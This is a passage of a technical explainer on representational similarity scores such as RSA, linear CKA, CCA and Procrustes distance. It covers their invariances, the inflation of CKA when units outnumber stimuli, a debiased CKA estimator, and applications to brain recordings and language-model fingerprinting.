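# When representational similarity scores mislead: stimuli, dimensionality and preprocessing

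## What does a representational similarity score compare?

A representational similarity score is a single number that summarizes how similar two systems' internal activity is. The systems may be two neural networks, two layers of one network, two brain regions, or a network and a brain. A researcher presents the same stimuli (images, sentences, sounds) to both, records the internal activity each stimulus evokes, and computes the score from the two recordings. The calculation does not include what the systems do with that activity, such as which label a network outputs.

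*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey that formally defines 53 similarity measures, describes how the scores are used. Researchers study how width, depth and training objective change what a network learns, and compare vision networks with the brains of mice and humans. Engineers use the same scores to make a small network imitate a large one, or to keep the members of an ensemble from all learning the same thing. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) found that layers settle in order during training, starting with those nearest the input. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) made a convolutional network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, and found that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Consistent with this, the accuracy of simple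 classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Neuroscientists also use the scores to relate recordings from different kinds of sensor, as *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* does with EEG and fMRI.

### Two tables with no common columns

A representational similarity score is computed from two matrices, one for each system. The first system's representation matrix, X, has one row for each of n stimuli and one column for each unit. A unit is whatever the researcher measured, such as an artificial neuron, a recorded neuron, a voxel in a brain scan or a sensor. Each row is the activity pattern for one stimulus. The second system's representation matrix, Y, has rows for the same n stimuli in the same order.

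The rows of X and Y correspond because the stimuli are the same, but the columns do not. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network and a copy of it with its neurons renumbered. The two networks are equivalent for all practical purposes, yet subtracting one matrix from the other entry by entry gives a difference well above zero. If the systems have different numbers of units, the matrices can't be subtracted at all. Voxels and artificial neurons also have no natural pairing, and *Representational geometry*, a review of the neuroscience, notes that establishing such a mapping generally takes a separate experimental data set.

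Because the two systems' columns have no given correspondence, a similarity score must either compare relations among the shared stimuli or fit a mapping between the two sets of columns and measure how good the fit is.

### Five families of score

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the first approach. Within each system, the researcher computes a distance between the activity patterns of every pair of stimuli. The n-by-n table of these distances is the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. It is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes it, so it holds n(n − 1)/2 separate numbers. The score is the correlation between the two systems' lists of distances:

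$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in 2008. According to Klabunde and colleagues, they compared activity patterns by their Pearson correlation across units and then compared the two RDMs by Spearman's rank correlation, while suggesting Euclidean and other distances as alternatives. A researcher using RSA must therefore choose how to compare the patterns and how to compare the RDMs, and these choices matter a good deal.

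Linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA) works with inner products where RSA works with distances. The Gram matrix $K_X = XX^\top$ holds the inner product between the patterns of every pair of stimuli. Centring means subtracting from each unit its average over the stimuli; in the notation of *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) this turns K into $\bar K = HKH$, where $H = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/n$. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, with each treated as one long vector:

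$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle \bar K_X,\bar K_Y\rangle_F}{\|\bar K_X\|_F\,\|\bar K_Y\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\langle A,B\rangle_F$ is the sum of the entrywise products and $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The right-hand form, which requires X and Y to be centred, comes from Kornblith and colleagues. Its numerator sums the squared inner products between every unit of one system and every unit of the other, so the score can be built from pairs of units as well as pairs of stimuli. For Euclidean distance, the Gram matrix and the RDM encode the same geometry, since $D_{ij}^2 = K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used metrics for comparing networks.

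Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) fits a mapping. It looks for one weighted sum of the units of X and one weighted sum of the units of Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the stimuli. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the smaller system runs out of dimensions. The score is the average of the $\rho_i$, or of their squares. Two variants address the worry that CCA gives a tiny, noisy direction the same vote as a dominant one. SVCCA first discards the smallest principal components of each system, usually keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, and runs CCA on the rest. PWCCA keeps everything but takes a weighted average:

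$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle|$$

where $x_j$ is the column of unit j in X and $h_i$ is the i-th weighted sum. The weights use only X, so exchanging the two systems can change the score.

Procrustes distance also fits a mapping, but a much stiffer one. The researcher may rotate and reflect the cloud of patterns in Y, without stretching it, until it lies as close as possible to the cloud in X:

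$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*}$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. A distance of zero means the representations are identical up to rotation, so lower values mean greater similarity, unlike in the other scores. For systems of unequal size, one can pad the smaller with columns of zeros, as *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) explains, or use the right-hand formula. Williams and colleagues also define an angular version, the arccosine of $\|X^\top Y\|_*/(\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F)$ for centred data. Both versions obey the triangle inequality, so two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other. The usual CCA, RSA and CKA scores lack this property, which makes them awkward for clustering networks by similarity.

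Mutual kNN throws away nearly all the distances. For each stimulus i the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest neighbours in Y, and counts the overlap:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)|}{k}$$

The score depends on which items are neighbours, not on how far away they are, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses. It also depends on k, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that it must reach 1 once k includes the whole set. The metric became prominent through *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh and colleagues argued that large models are converging on a common representation. They had first tried CKA, but it showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality, and they judged its definition of alignment too strict for their purpose.

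### Four stimuli, worked by hand

Two imaginary systems, each with two units, process the same four pictures. In both systems, unit 1 responds to what object a picture shows and unit 2 responds to the object's colour.

| Stimulus | System A, unit 1 | System A, unit 2 | System B, unit 1 | System B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white cat | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| black cat | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| white van | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
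| black van | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit averages are 3 and 2 in system A, 2 and 3 in system B. Subtracting them gives the centred patterns (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) for A and (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2), (−1, −2) for B. Both are rectangles, A's long in the direction of kind and B's long in the direction of colour. Taking inner products between every pair of rows gives the centred Gram matrices:

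$$\bar K_A=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-3&-5\\3&5&-5&-3\\-3&-5&5&3\\-5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix}\qquad \bar K_B=\begin{pmatrix}5&-3&3&-5\\-3&5&-5&3\\3&-5&5&-3\\-5&3&-3&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Linear CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, sums the products, and divides by the product of the matrices' norms. Each row contributes 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, so the sum is 128. The squared entries of each matrix sum to 4 × 68 = 272, so each norm is √272 and CKA = 128/272 ≈ 0.47. The numerator can also be computed from the units. The centred unit-1 columns have inner product 8, as do the unit-2 columns, and the cross terms are zero, which again gives 8² + 8² = 128.

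For RSA, we can compute the squared distances from the Gram matrices. In system A, the squared distance between the white cat and the black cat is 5 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 4.

| Pair | Squared distance in A (rank) | Squared distance in B (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| white cat, black cat | 4 (1.5) | 16 (3.5) |
| white cat, white van | 16 (3.5) | 4 (1.5) |
| white cat, black van | 20 (5.5) | 20 (5.5) |
| black cat, white van | 20 (5.5) | 20 (5.5) |
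| black cat, black van | 16 (3.5) | 4 (1.5) |
| white van, black van | 4 (1.5) | 16 (3.5) |

The ranks correlate at 0.50, which is the Spearman version of RSA. The Pearson correlation of the same squared distances is −0.04. (Correlation distance, the original choice, would be useless here, because two patterns over only two units correlate at exactly plus or minus one whenever the correlation exists at all.)

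Scores from the other families vary more widely. B's centred columns are A's multiplied by ½ and by 2, so weighted sums of one reproduce the other perfectly, and CCA and PWCCA both give 1. SVCCA also gives 1 at the usual 99 percent threshold. But the main component of each system explains 80 percent of its variance, so at a threshold of 75 percent SVCCA would keep only kind in A and only colour in B, and the score would drop to 0. For Procrustes, both squared norms are 20 and the nuclear norm is 16, so the distance is √(20 + 20 − 32) ≈ 2.83, and the angular version is arccos(16/20), about 37 degrees. Mutual kNN is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. At k = 1, the white cat's nearest neighbour is the black cat in A and the white van in B, and the nearest neighbours of the other three stimuli also differ between A and B.

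The scores in this example range from about 0 to 1 because B is a stretched copy of A and the formulas respond differently to stretching. The example has no noise or sampling error.

### Invariance is a claim about sameness

A score is invariant to a change in a representation if the change does not affect the score. The table lists the most important invariances, with "Yes" meaning that the score stays the same. It assumes that the researcher centres the data before computing a Procrustes distance.

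| Score | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Constant offset per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | no | yes |
| RSA, correlation distance | no | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the kept components span the same space | yes |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | yes |
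| Procrustes distance | yes | no | no | yes |
| Angular Procrustes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mutual kNN, Euclidean neighbours | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mutual kNN, cosine neighbours | yes | yes | no | no |

Most entries follow from how stimuli are compared within each system. According to *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), if rotating the patterns doesn't change the distances or inner products between stimuli, it can't change the RSA or CKA score. Correlation distance needs more care because the literature is inconsistent about it. Klabunde and colleagues list it as unaffected by translation, but this is true only if the translation adds the same constant to every unit. For example, the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) correlate at −1, but adding 10 to the first unit in both raises the correlation to 0.98. A rotation can also change the correlation,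 because it changes each pattern's mean across units, which the correlation subtracts.

Which column ought to say "yes" is a question about what counts as the same representation, and people have disagreed about it mostly over the invertible linear map. Raghu and colleagues wanted invariance to it. The next layer of a network computes a function of XW, where W is a table of weights. Replace X by XA for an invertible matrix A, replace W by $A^{-1}W$, and the output is exactly what it was. If no later layer can tell the difference, why should the score? On this view systems A and B of the example are the same, and CCA's verdict of 1 is correct. (SVCCA itself, which they presented as invariant to such maps, is so only while the truncation keeps the same subspace, as Kornblith and colleagues pointed out. The jump from 1 to 0 above is that caveat at work.)

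Kornblith and colleagues replied that gradient descent is itself sensitive to an invertible linear map. It learns along high-variance directions first, so stretching the activations changes what a network goes on to learn. The large principal components also come out similar in networks trained from different random starts, which suggests that their size is a real feature of what the network has learned. A score that ignores size gives the same result for networks that agree only in their largest components as for networks that agree only in their smallest. They also proved that any index with this invariance gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as stimuli. In the four-picture example, each centred column of length four must sum to zero, so the columns lie in a three-dimensional space. Three independent units span that space, so two systems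 with three such units each get a CCA score of 1 whatever they represent. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step inside networks, is an invertible linear map and does change a network's behaviour.

These are good arguments against full linear invariance, but a measure that is sensitive to the stretching of a direction also responds when the stretching is accidental. If the experimenter had recorded four copies of A's colour unit instead of one, A's CKA with B would rise from 0.47 to 0.86, with no new information in the data. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) criticises RSA and CKA on raw activations for this sensitivity. Both respond to unequal scaling, duplicated units and biased measurement, so two networks that match exactly in that paper's sense might not score highly.

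The usual argument for ignoring rotation is that rotations include renumberings of the units, which any score has to ignore. But a rotation can also spread one neuron's selectivity over a thousand others, and someone who cares what individual neurons respond to will not call the result the same representation. For that purpose, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) offers a metric that pairs units softly and does not ignore general rotations. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", where rotation destroys the meaning of the axes. Ignoring even renumbering can discard too much. Williams and colleagues note that when a researcher flattens a convolutional layer into one long vector, the standard metrics treat an image with its positions scrambled as equivalent to the intact one.

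Uniform scaling and offsets are less controversial. A scale-free score assumes that overall gain carries no content, which seems unavoidable when one system is measured in spikes per second and the other in unitless activations. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains that plain Procrustes distance depends on gain but the angular version does not. Centring the data to remove offsets assumes that a unit's baseline is irrelevant, which may be false for a network whose computation depends on the angles of its activation vectors.

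### Three ways for a score to mislead

A similarity score can mislead even when the metric's invariances suit the research question. It helps to distinguish the ways this can happen because their remedies have little in common.

A set of 500 images stands in for a larger population, and the measured units often do too, so the estimated similarity may differ from the value that unlimited data would give. The error can be large and biased in one direction, most notoriously upwards when units outnumber stimuli. It can also shrink slowly as stimuli are added. Williams and colleagues computed a rotation-invariant distance between convolutional layers of two networks on growing samples of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the distance was still increasing when they had used all 10,000 test images.

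The value may also be right but driven by something incidental. Klabunde and colleagues describe an example from Jones and colleagues (2022). If one network represented only hair and another only eyes, CKA would still be high on photographs of faces, because photographs that show one feature usually show the other. When Jones and colleagues generated synthetic images that broke up such pairings, the similarity fell drastically. More ordinary photographs would not have revealed the difference, because the high score was accurate for photographs of that kind.

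Finally, a score can be correct and reflect what the researcher meant to measure, yet not support the conclusion drawn from it. The most common mistake is to infer similar behaviour from similar representations. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But as Klabunde and colleagues explain, networks that behave alike can have dissimilar representations, and a high similarity score need not mean similar behaviour. The scale can also be misread. CKA is a cosine, so a score of 0.95 may seem close to identity but corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. Some inferences do have a proof behind them. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations constrains the average distance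 between the results of decoding from the two systems.

The same problem arises with the cats and vans. A linear readout recovers both kind and colour perfectly from either system A or system B, although a CKA of 0.47 might suggest that they carry different information. Every picture's nearest neighbour also differs between the two systems, even though a CCA of 1 might suggest that they organise the pictures in the same way.

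## Why can unrelated representations score highly when units outnumber stimuli?

Unlike the four pictures, the stimuli in a real study are usually a sample, and often a small one. A hidden layer of a language model has thousands of units, and a region of visual cortex spans hundreds of voxels. When units or voxels outnumber stimuli, linear CKA can come close to 1 even for unrelated data. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two independent matrices of Gaussian noise, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns. The CKA between them was 0.976.

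### Nearly orthogonal patterns

Suppose the d units of a system respond to every stimulus with independent noise of mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product of a pattern with itself is a sum of d squares and is close to d. The inner product of two different patterns is a sum of d products that are negative as often as positive, so most of them cancel, leaving a total of order √d. The cosine between two patterns is therefore around 1/√d, or 0.011 for 8,192 units. The patterns have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another.

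The Gram matrix of such a system has values near d on its diagonal and much smaller values elsewhere. Divided by d, it approaches the identity matrix as d grows. The Gram matrix of a second noisy system with many units also approaches a multiple of the identity, so the two matrices become similar, even though all the systems have in common is that each stimulus resembles itself more than it resembles the others. Centring only changes the common limit from the identity to the matrix H.

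Counting terms gives the size of the effect. The numerator of CKA sums the products of corresponding entries of the two Gram matrices. The n diagonal products average $d_1d_2$ each, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of units, and the off-diagonal products average zero. The expected numerator is thus $n\,d_1d_2$, and all of it comes from the diagonal. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove the centred version of this result in terms of units:

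$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2=\frac{d_1d_2}{n-1},\qquad C=\frac{X^\top Y}{n-1}$$

Here C is the table of covariances between the units of X and the units of Y. The squared covariance of two unrelated units averages 1/(n − 1) by chance, so the average total over all $d_1d_2$ pairs is $d_1d_2/(n - 1)$. Gröger and colleagues call this total the null interaction energy.

For the denominator, the squared diagonal entries of one Gram matrix average d² + 2d and the squared off-diagonal entries average d, so the squared norm is about nd(d + n + 1). Dividing gives the null baseline:

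$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{null}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_1}{d_1+n+1}\cdot\frac{d_2}{d_2+n+1}}$$

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) reports an equivalent formula and credits it to Smilde and colleagues, who derived it for the RV coefficient. This older statistic equals linear CKA when the data are centred.

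When both representations have d units, the baseline reduces to d/(d + n + 1), where n is the number of stimuli. It is 0.50 with 1,024 stimuli and 1,024 units, 0.95 with 200 stimuli and 4,096 units, and 0.09 with 10,000 stimuli and 1,024 units. For the noise matrices of Tang and colleagues, the formula gives 0.976, the value they measured.

Researchers, including Gröger and colleagues, often quote the baseline as of order d/n. This is a good approximation only when d is much smaller than n. With 10,000 stimuli and 1,024 units, d/n is 0.10 and the baseline is 0.09. When d = n, d/n is 1 but the baseline is 0.50, and when d = 8n, d/n is 8 but the baseline is 0.89.

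The formula also limits how high the score can go when only one system is wide. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 × 1,024 reference matrix of noise with a second matrix whose width they raised from 10 columns to 250,000. By the formula, the score should climb from 0.07 and level off near 0.71, because the reference contributes a factor of √(1024/2049) however wide the other matrix becomes. They describe CKA as reaching its maximum on random data of differing proportions, but that cannot happen in this design if the approximation holds. A score near 1 requires both systems to have many more units than there are stimuli.

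### The bias when something is shared

The inflation doesn't disappear when the systems really do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues consider two systems that each mix a shared signal with private noise, so that the true CKA, with unlimited stimuli, is some value below 1. They prove that for a fixed number of stimuli the measured CKA still tends to 1 as the widths grow. Counting terms as before gives the intermediate values. If B is the null baseline for systems of equal width, then

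$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{measured}}\approx B+(1-B)\,\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{true}}$$

With 200 stimuli and 4,096 units, unrelated systems score 0.953 and systems with a true CKA of 0.25 score 0.965. The bias compresses the whole range of true values into scores between about 0.95 and 1, so a large difference in similarity changes the score only slightly.

Real activations are less extreme than this, because units are correlated and a few directions carry much of the variance. For Gaussian patterns with unequal variances, the same derivation goes through with d replaced by

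$$\gamma=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, use this quantity, the participation ratio, as their measure of intrinsic dimensionality. It equals d when all directions have the same variance and falls towards 1 when one direction dominates. A layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 50 has a baseline of 0.20 on 200 stimuli, not 0.95. The number of columns is therefore only an upper limit on the trouble, though wider layers do tend to be worse off. Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers of different widths on the same 1,024 images, and the chance level, which they estimated by shuffling the images, rose with the combined width of each pair (a correlation of 0.88).

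### Brains, networks and noise

Murphy and colleagues tested how the bias affects a standard comparison between brains and networks. They used THINGS, a public collection of human brain responses to photographs of objects. The fMRI data cover 720 object classes and three participants. The MEG data, which record magnetic fields outside the head, cover 1,854 classes and four participants. Murphy and colleagues used three of those four, and only the 39 sensors over the back of the head. The two networks were ResNet18, a common image classifier, and CORnet-S, whose designers modelled its stages on the primate visual system. Each network was given one image per class.

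They ran every comparison three times. The first run used the matched data. In the second, they shuffled the rows of the brain data, so that a network's response to one picture was paired with the brain's response to another. In the third, they replaced the brain data with Gaussian noise of the same dimensions.

Ordinary CKA between each network and pure noise was high. Matched fMRI responses from primary visual cortex (V1) scored slightly higher than shuffled ones, while matched and shuffled MEG data scored the same. For both fMRI and MEG, CKA rose from layer to layer through the networks even when the data were shuffled, so a researcher without the shuffled control could have reported a trend across layers that had nothing to do with the pictures. Debiased CKA, a corrected version, was zero for noise and shuffled data. It was small but positive for matched fMRI and showed no similarity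 for matched MEG.

Comparisons between brain regions have the same problem, because regions differ in size. V1 averaged 997 voxels across the three participants, and the left fusiform face area averaged 112. If both contained only noise, the formula would give V1 about twice the face area's CKA with any given network layer. The corrected score removed this advantage and recovered a pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas match early layers best and later areas match later ones. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled progressively more of the images, the match between V1 and the first layers of ResNet18 faded. The scores for the left parahippocampal place area, a scene-selective region, did not change, because they reflected no stimulus-driven similarity.

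Murphy and colleagues found that shuffled brain data and noise of the same size gave different ordinary CKA scores, even when the noise matched each voxel's mean and standard deviation. They suggest that ordinary CKA also responds to a generalised pattern typical of brain recordings. A simpler explanation is that the two controls have different null baselines. They drew the noise independently for each voxel, which removed the correlations between voxels and so raised the participation ratio, whereas shuffling rows preserves those correlations. If this explanation is right, shuffled data are the better guide to the baseline of a real recording. Their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

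The evidence for the correction is stronger than the evidence for any particular match between brain and network here. The corrected fMRI scores are small, which Murphy and colleagues attribute partly to having only 720 images, and the MEG result may reflect their choice of preprocessing.

### Baselines of the other scores

CCA is the score most vulnerable to this problem. With four pictures, three independent units per system force a score of 1, and some of the correlations become perfect with fewer units. Each unit's centred responses to four stimuli form a vector in a three-dimensional space, where two independent units span a plane through the origin. Two such planes always share a line, so any two systems with two independent units each have a first canonical correlation of exactly 1 on four stimuli. This result was therefore guaranteed in the cats and vans example.

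In general, at least $d_1+d_2-(n-1)$ of the correlations must equal 1. At least one must equal 1 once each system has about half as many units as there are stimuli, and all of them must once either system has $n-1$ independent units. With fewer units than that, the mean squared correlation between unrelated Gaussian systems is the larger of $d_1$ and $d_2$ divided by $n-1$.

The simulations by Gröger and colleagues are partly consistent with this. Their mean CCA peaked when d was about n, then declined in proportion to n/d. The decline seems to come from dividing the sum of n − 1 perfect correlations by d instead of by n − 1. PWCCA rose to its ceiling and stayed there. SVCCA barely changed with d because they first projected the data onto a small, fixed number of components. The common rule of keeping 99 percent of the variance would offer much less protection, since it keeps nearly every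 component when the data are noise.

Procrustes distance can mislead for the same geometric reason as CKA. A rotation can map any set of n mutually orthogonal patterns of equal length onto any other such set, so two very wide noise matrices look like rotated copies of each other. For unrelated representations, the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, known as Bures similarity, also falls toward zero more slowly than CKA as stimuli are added. With Gaussian data and d well below n, it is about 0.85√(d/n), which is still 0.27 with 10,000 stimuli and 1,024 units.

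*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) shows the difference on trained networks with a control that shuffled the pairing of 2,048 inputs for three ImageNet classifiers. After shuffling, debiased CKA was at most 0.00054 and RSA was within 0.007 of zero, but Bures similarity stayed between 0.264 and 0.294. Armenta therefore warns against reading much into the Bures values of 0.478 to 0.595 between different architectures, which are only 1.6 to 2.3 times this baseline. The warning may be too severe, because those comparisons used 25,000 images. If the baseline is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, it should be closer to 0.1 there.

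RSA avoids the bias because it leaves out the diagonal of the RDM and correlates the distances, which subtracts their average. In high dimensions, all the distances within a system are nearly equal, but their deviations from the average are independent between unrelated systems.

Mutual kNN has a small baseline that does not depend on width. If the two systems are unrelated, the k neighbours of a stimulus in Y are a random draw from the other n − 1 stimuli, regardless of its neighbours in X. Each therefore has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among the k neighbours in X, which makes k/(n − 1) the expected share in common. With 1,024 stimuli and k = 10, this is just under 0.01. The researcher chooses k and can hold it constant across models, whereas the architecture determines d. The baseline is low only if k is small relative to n, and with k = 512 it would be 0.50.

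The table gives approximate expected scores for unrelated Gaussian data when both systems have d units.

| Score | n = 10,000, d = 1,024 | n = 1,024, d = 1,024 | n = 200, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of angular Procrustes | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| RSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
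| Debiased CKA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Taking the bias out of CKA

Chun and colleagues trace the bias to comparisons of a stimulus with itself. CKA's numerator should estimate an average over pairs of independently drawn stimuli, where each pair's similarity in X is multiplied by its similarity in Y. The standard calculation averages over all n² cells of the Gram matrices, including the n cells that compare a stimulus with itself. Those cells hold squared lengths, which are positive whether or not the systems are related. They make up 1/n of the total, so they have little effect when there are many stimuli.

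The first step of the correction is to set the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. This isn't quite enough, because centring brings some of the coincidence back. The average that one subtracts from each pattern includes that pattern itself, and as a result the centred patterns of pure noise have inner products that average −d/n instead of zero, in both systems alike. The second step therefore changes the centring. With $K_{ij}$ now standing for a Gram matrix with an empty diagonal, the corrected entries for i ≠ j are

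$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{lj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m}K_{lm}$$

and the diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two corrected matrices. Song and colleagues derived the underlying estimator, Székely and Rizzo found this form of it, and Kornblith and colleagues brought it into CKA in an updated version of their paper.

For the cats and vans, every row of the centred Gram matrices sums to −5 once the diagonals are set to zero, so the correction adds 5/3 to each off-diagonal entry. The white cat's row becomes 14/3, −4/3, −10/3 in system A and −4/3, 14/3, −10/3 in system B. In each row, the products of the two systems' corresponding entries sum to −4/3, and the squares sum to 104/3 in both systems. Debiased CKA is therefore −1/26, or about −0.04, compared with 0.47 for ordinary CKA. The debiased value equals the Pearson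 correlation between the two systems' squared distances, because all the centred patterns have the same length.

When the diagonal is excluded, a slightly negative score is normal sampling error around zero. Ordinary CKA can't go below zero, because the inner product of two centred Gram matrices is a sum of squares. Excluding the diagonal has to remove that guarantee, because an estimator that averages zero over unrelated data must fall below zero about as often as above it.

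Debiasing assumes that the stimuli are random draws from a much larger population. If the four pictures in the example are the entire population of interest, the diagonal belongs in the average and 0.47 is the correct value. Experimenters who present a complete set of conditions should decide whether to treat it as the whole population or as a sample before choosing an estimator.

The modified RV coefficient, which Smilde and colleagues proposed for the same problem, performs only the first step. It sets the diagonals of the Gram matrices to zero and takes the cosine between them. Both it and debiased CKA stayed near zero in the noise experiment by Murphy and colleagues, who preferred debiased CKA because it works with any kernel, not just the linear one. Debiased CKA is also preferable when stimuli are few, because centring the units first leaves −d/n in every off-diagonal cell, which gives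 the modified RV a baseline of about d/(d + n²). This baseline is negligible for 1,024 stimuli and 1,024 units but is 0.09 for 200 stimuli and 4,096 units.

CKA is hard to compute on large stimulus sets because a Gram matrix for 50,000 images has 2.5 billion entries. One can instead split the stimuli into batches, estimate the numerator and the two terms of the denominator in each batch, average each quantity over the batches, and then compute the ratio from the averages. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used a minibatch CKA of this kind in 2021. The method needs the unbiased estimator because averaging biased estimates does not remove the bias set by the batch size. With batches of 256 stimuli and 1,024 units, the biased estimator would give unrelated systems a score of 0.80 however many batches one averaged.

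### What debiasing leaves

The three estimates that make up debiased CKA are each unbiased, but the score is still slightly biased because calculating it involves division and square roots. Chun and colleagues show that averaging each estimate over N independent trials shrinks this bias in proportion to 1/N, and in their data it was already small. Recording only some of a system's units causes a larger error, which lowers the score and needs a separate correction. Debiased scores from small samples are also still imprecise, because debiasing centres the errors on zero without removing them.

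The most important limit is that similarity can be real without meaning what the researcher takes it to mean. Tang and colleagues found a case in model fingerprinting, which tests whether one language model derives from another. The REEF method feeds 200 probe sentences to both models, computes CKA between their hidden layers, and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. The layers have thousands of units, far more than the 200 stimuli, and in this regime noise scores above 0.9.

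Tang and colleagues repeated the procedure with 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven releases such as Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b. They drew 200 probes from TruthfulQA, a set of test questions, and recorded layer 18 at the last token.

| Pairs | Mean CKA | Mean debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Base and tuned version of the same model | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Unrelated models | 0.718 | 0.646 |

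Every unrelated pair scored above the 0.5 threshold under ordinary CKA. Debiasing lowered the scores, but the scores of related and unrelated pairs still overlapped. Base Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 with the unrelated base Qwen2.5-7b and 0.674 with its own tuned version.

Debiasing lowered the score only from 0.718 to 0.646 here, compared with 0.976 to 0.001 for noise. By the formula for partly similar systems, the drop to 0.646 implies a null baseline of about 0.2, which corresponds to a participation ratio of about 50. Few-stimulus bias accounted for only a small part of the fingerprints' high scores.

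To find where the rest came from, Tang and colleagues computed debiased CKA across layers for the seven base models, none of which derives from another, and found an average of 0.69. When they reset all the weights to random values, keeping the architectures and the probes, the average fell to 0.46. They conclude that training makes unrelated models more alike, and the drop supports this. But the untrained networks still scored well above zero. A likely reason is that random layers preserve some of the similarities among their inputs, so questions that start out alike remain alike in every network.

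## What do unmeasured units and noise do to the score?

Debiased CKA treats the stimuli as a sample but assumes that every unit has been measured. This assumption is reasonable for a network layer, where a researcher can read out every activation, but not for most brain recordings, in which a few hundred electrodes sample a far larger population of neurons. Recordings are also noisy, whereas a network usually gives the same response each time it processes the same image. Unmeasured units lower the score, while noise can lower or raise it, depending on which measurements share the noise.

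### Sampling columns as well as rows

Murphy and colleagues concluded that debiased CKA does not depend on the number of units, because it gave zero for random matrices of any width. Chun and colleagues dispute this reading. The null baseline of ordinary CKA falls to zero as stimuli are added, even if the number of units stays fixed, so debiasing corrects inflation caused by having too few stimuli. Random matrices also can't reveal a unit-sampling error that multiplies the true score, because their true score is zero.

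The error comes from CKA's denominator. The norm $\|X^\top X\|_F$ sums squared covariances over all pairs of units within one system, including the d pairs that match a unit with itself. These self-pairs contribute squared variances, which are large even if the units are uncorrelated. Self-pairs are a negligible share of all pairs in a full population of neurons, but 1/d of the pairs in a sample of d neurons. The numerator has no self-pairs because it pairs units of one system with units of the other, so the denominator is too large and the score too small.

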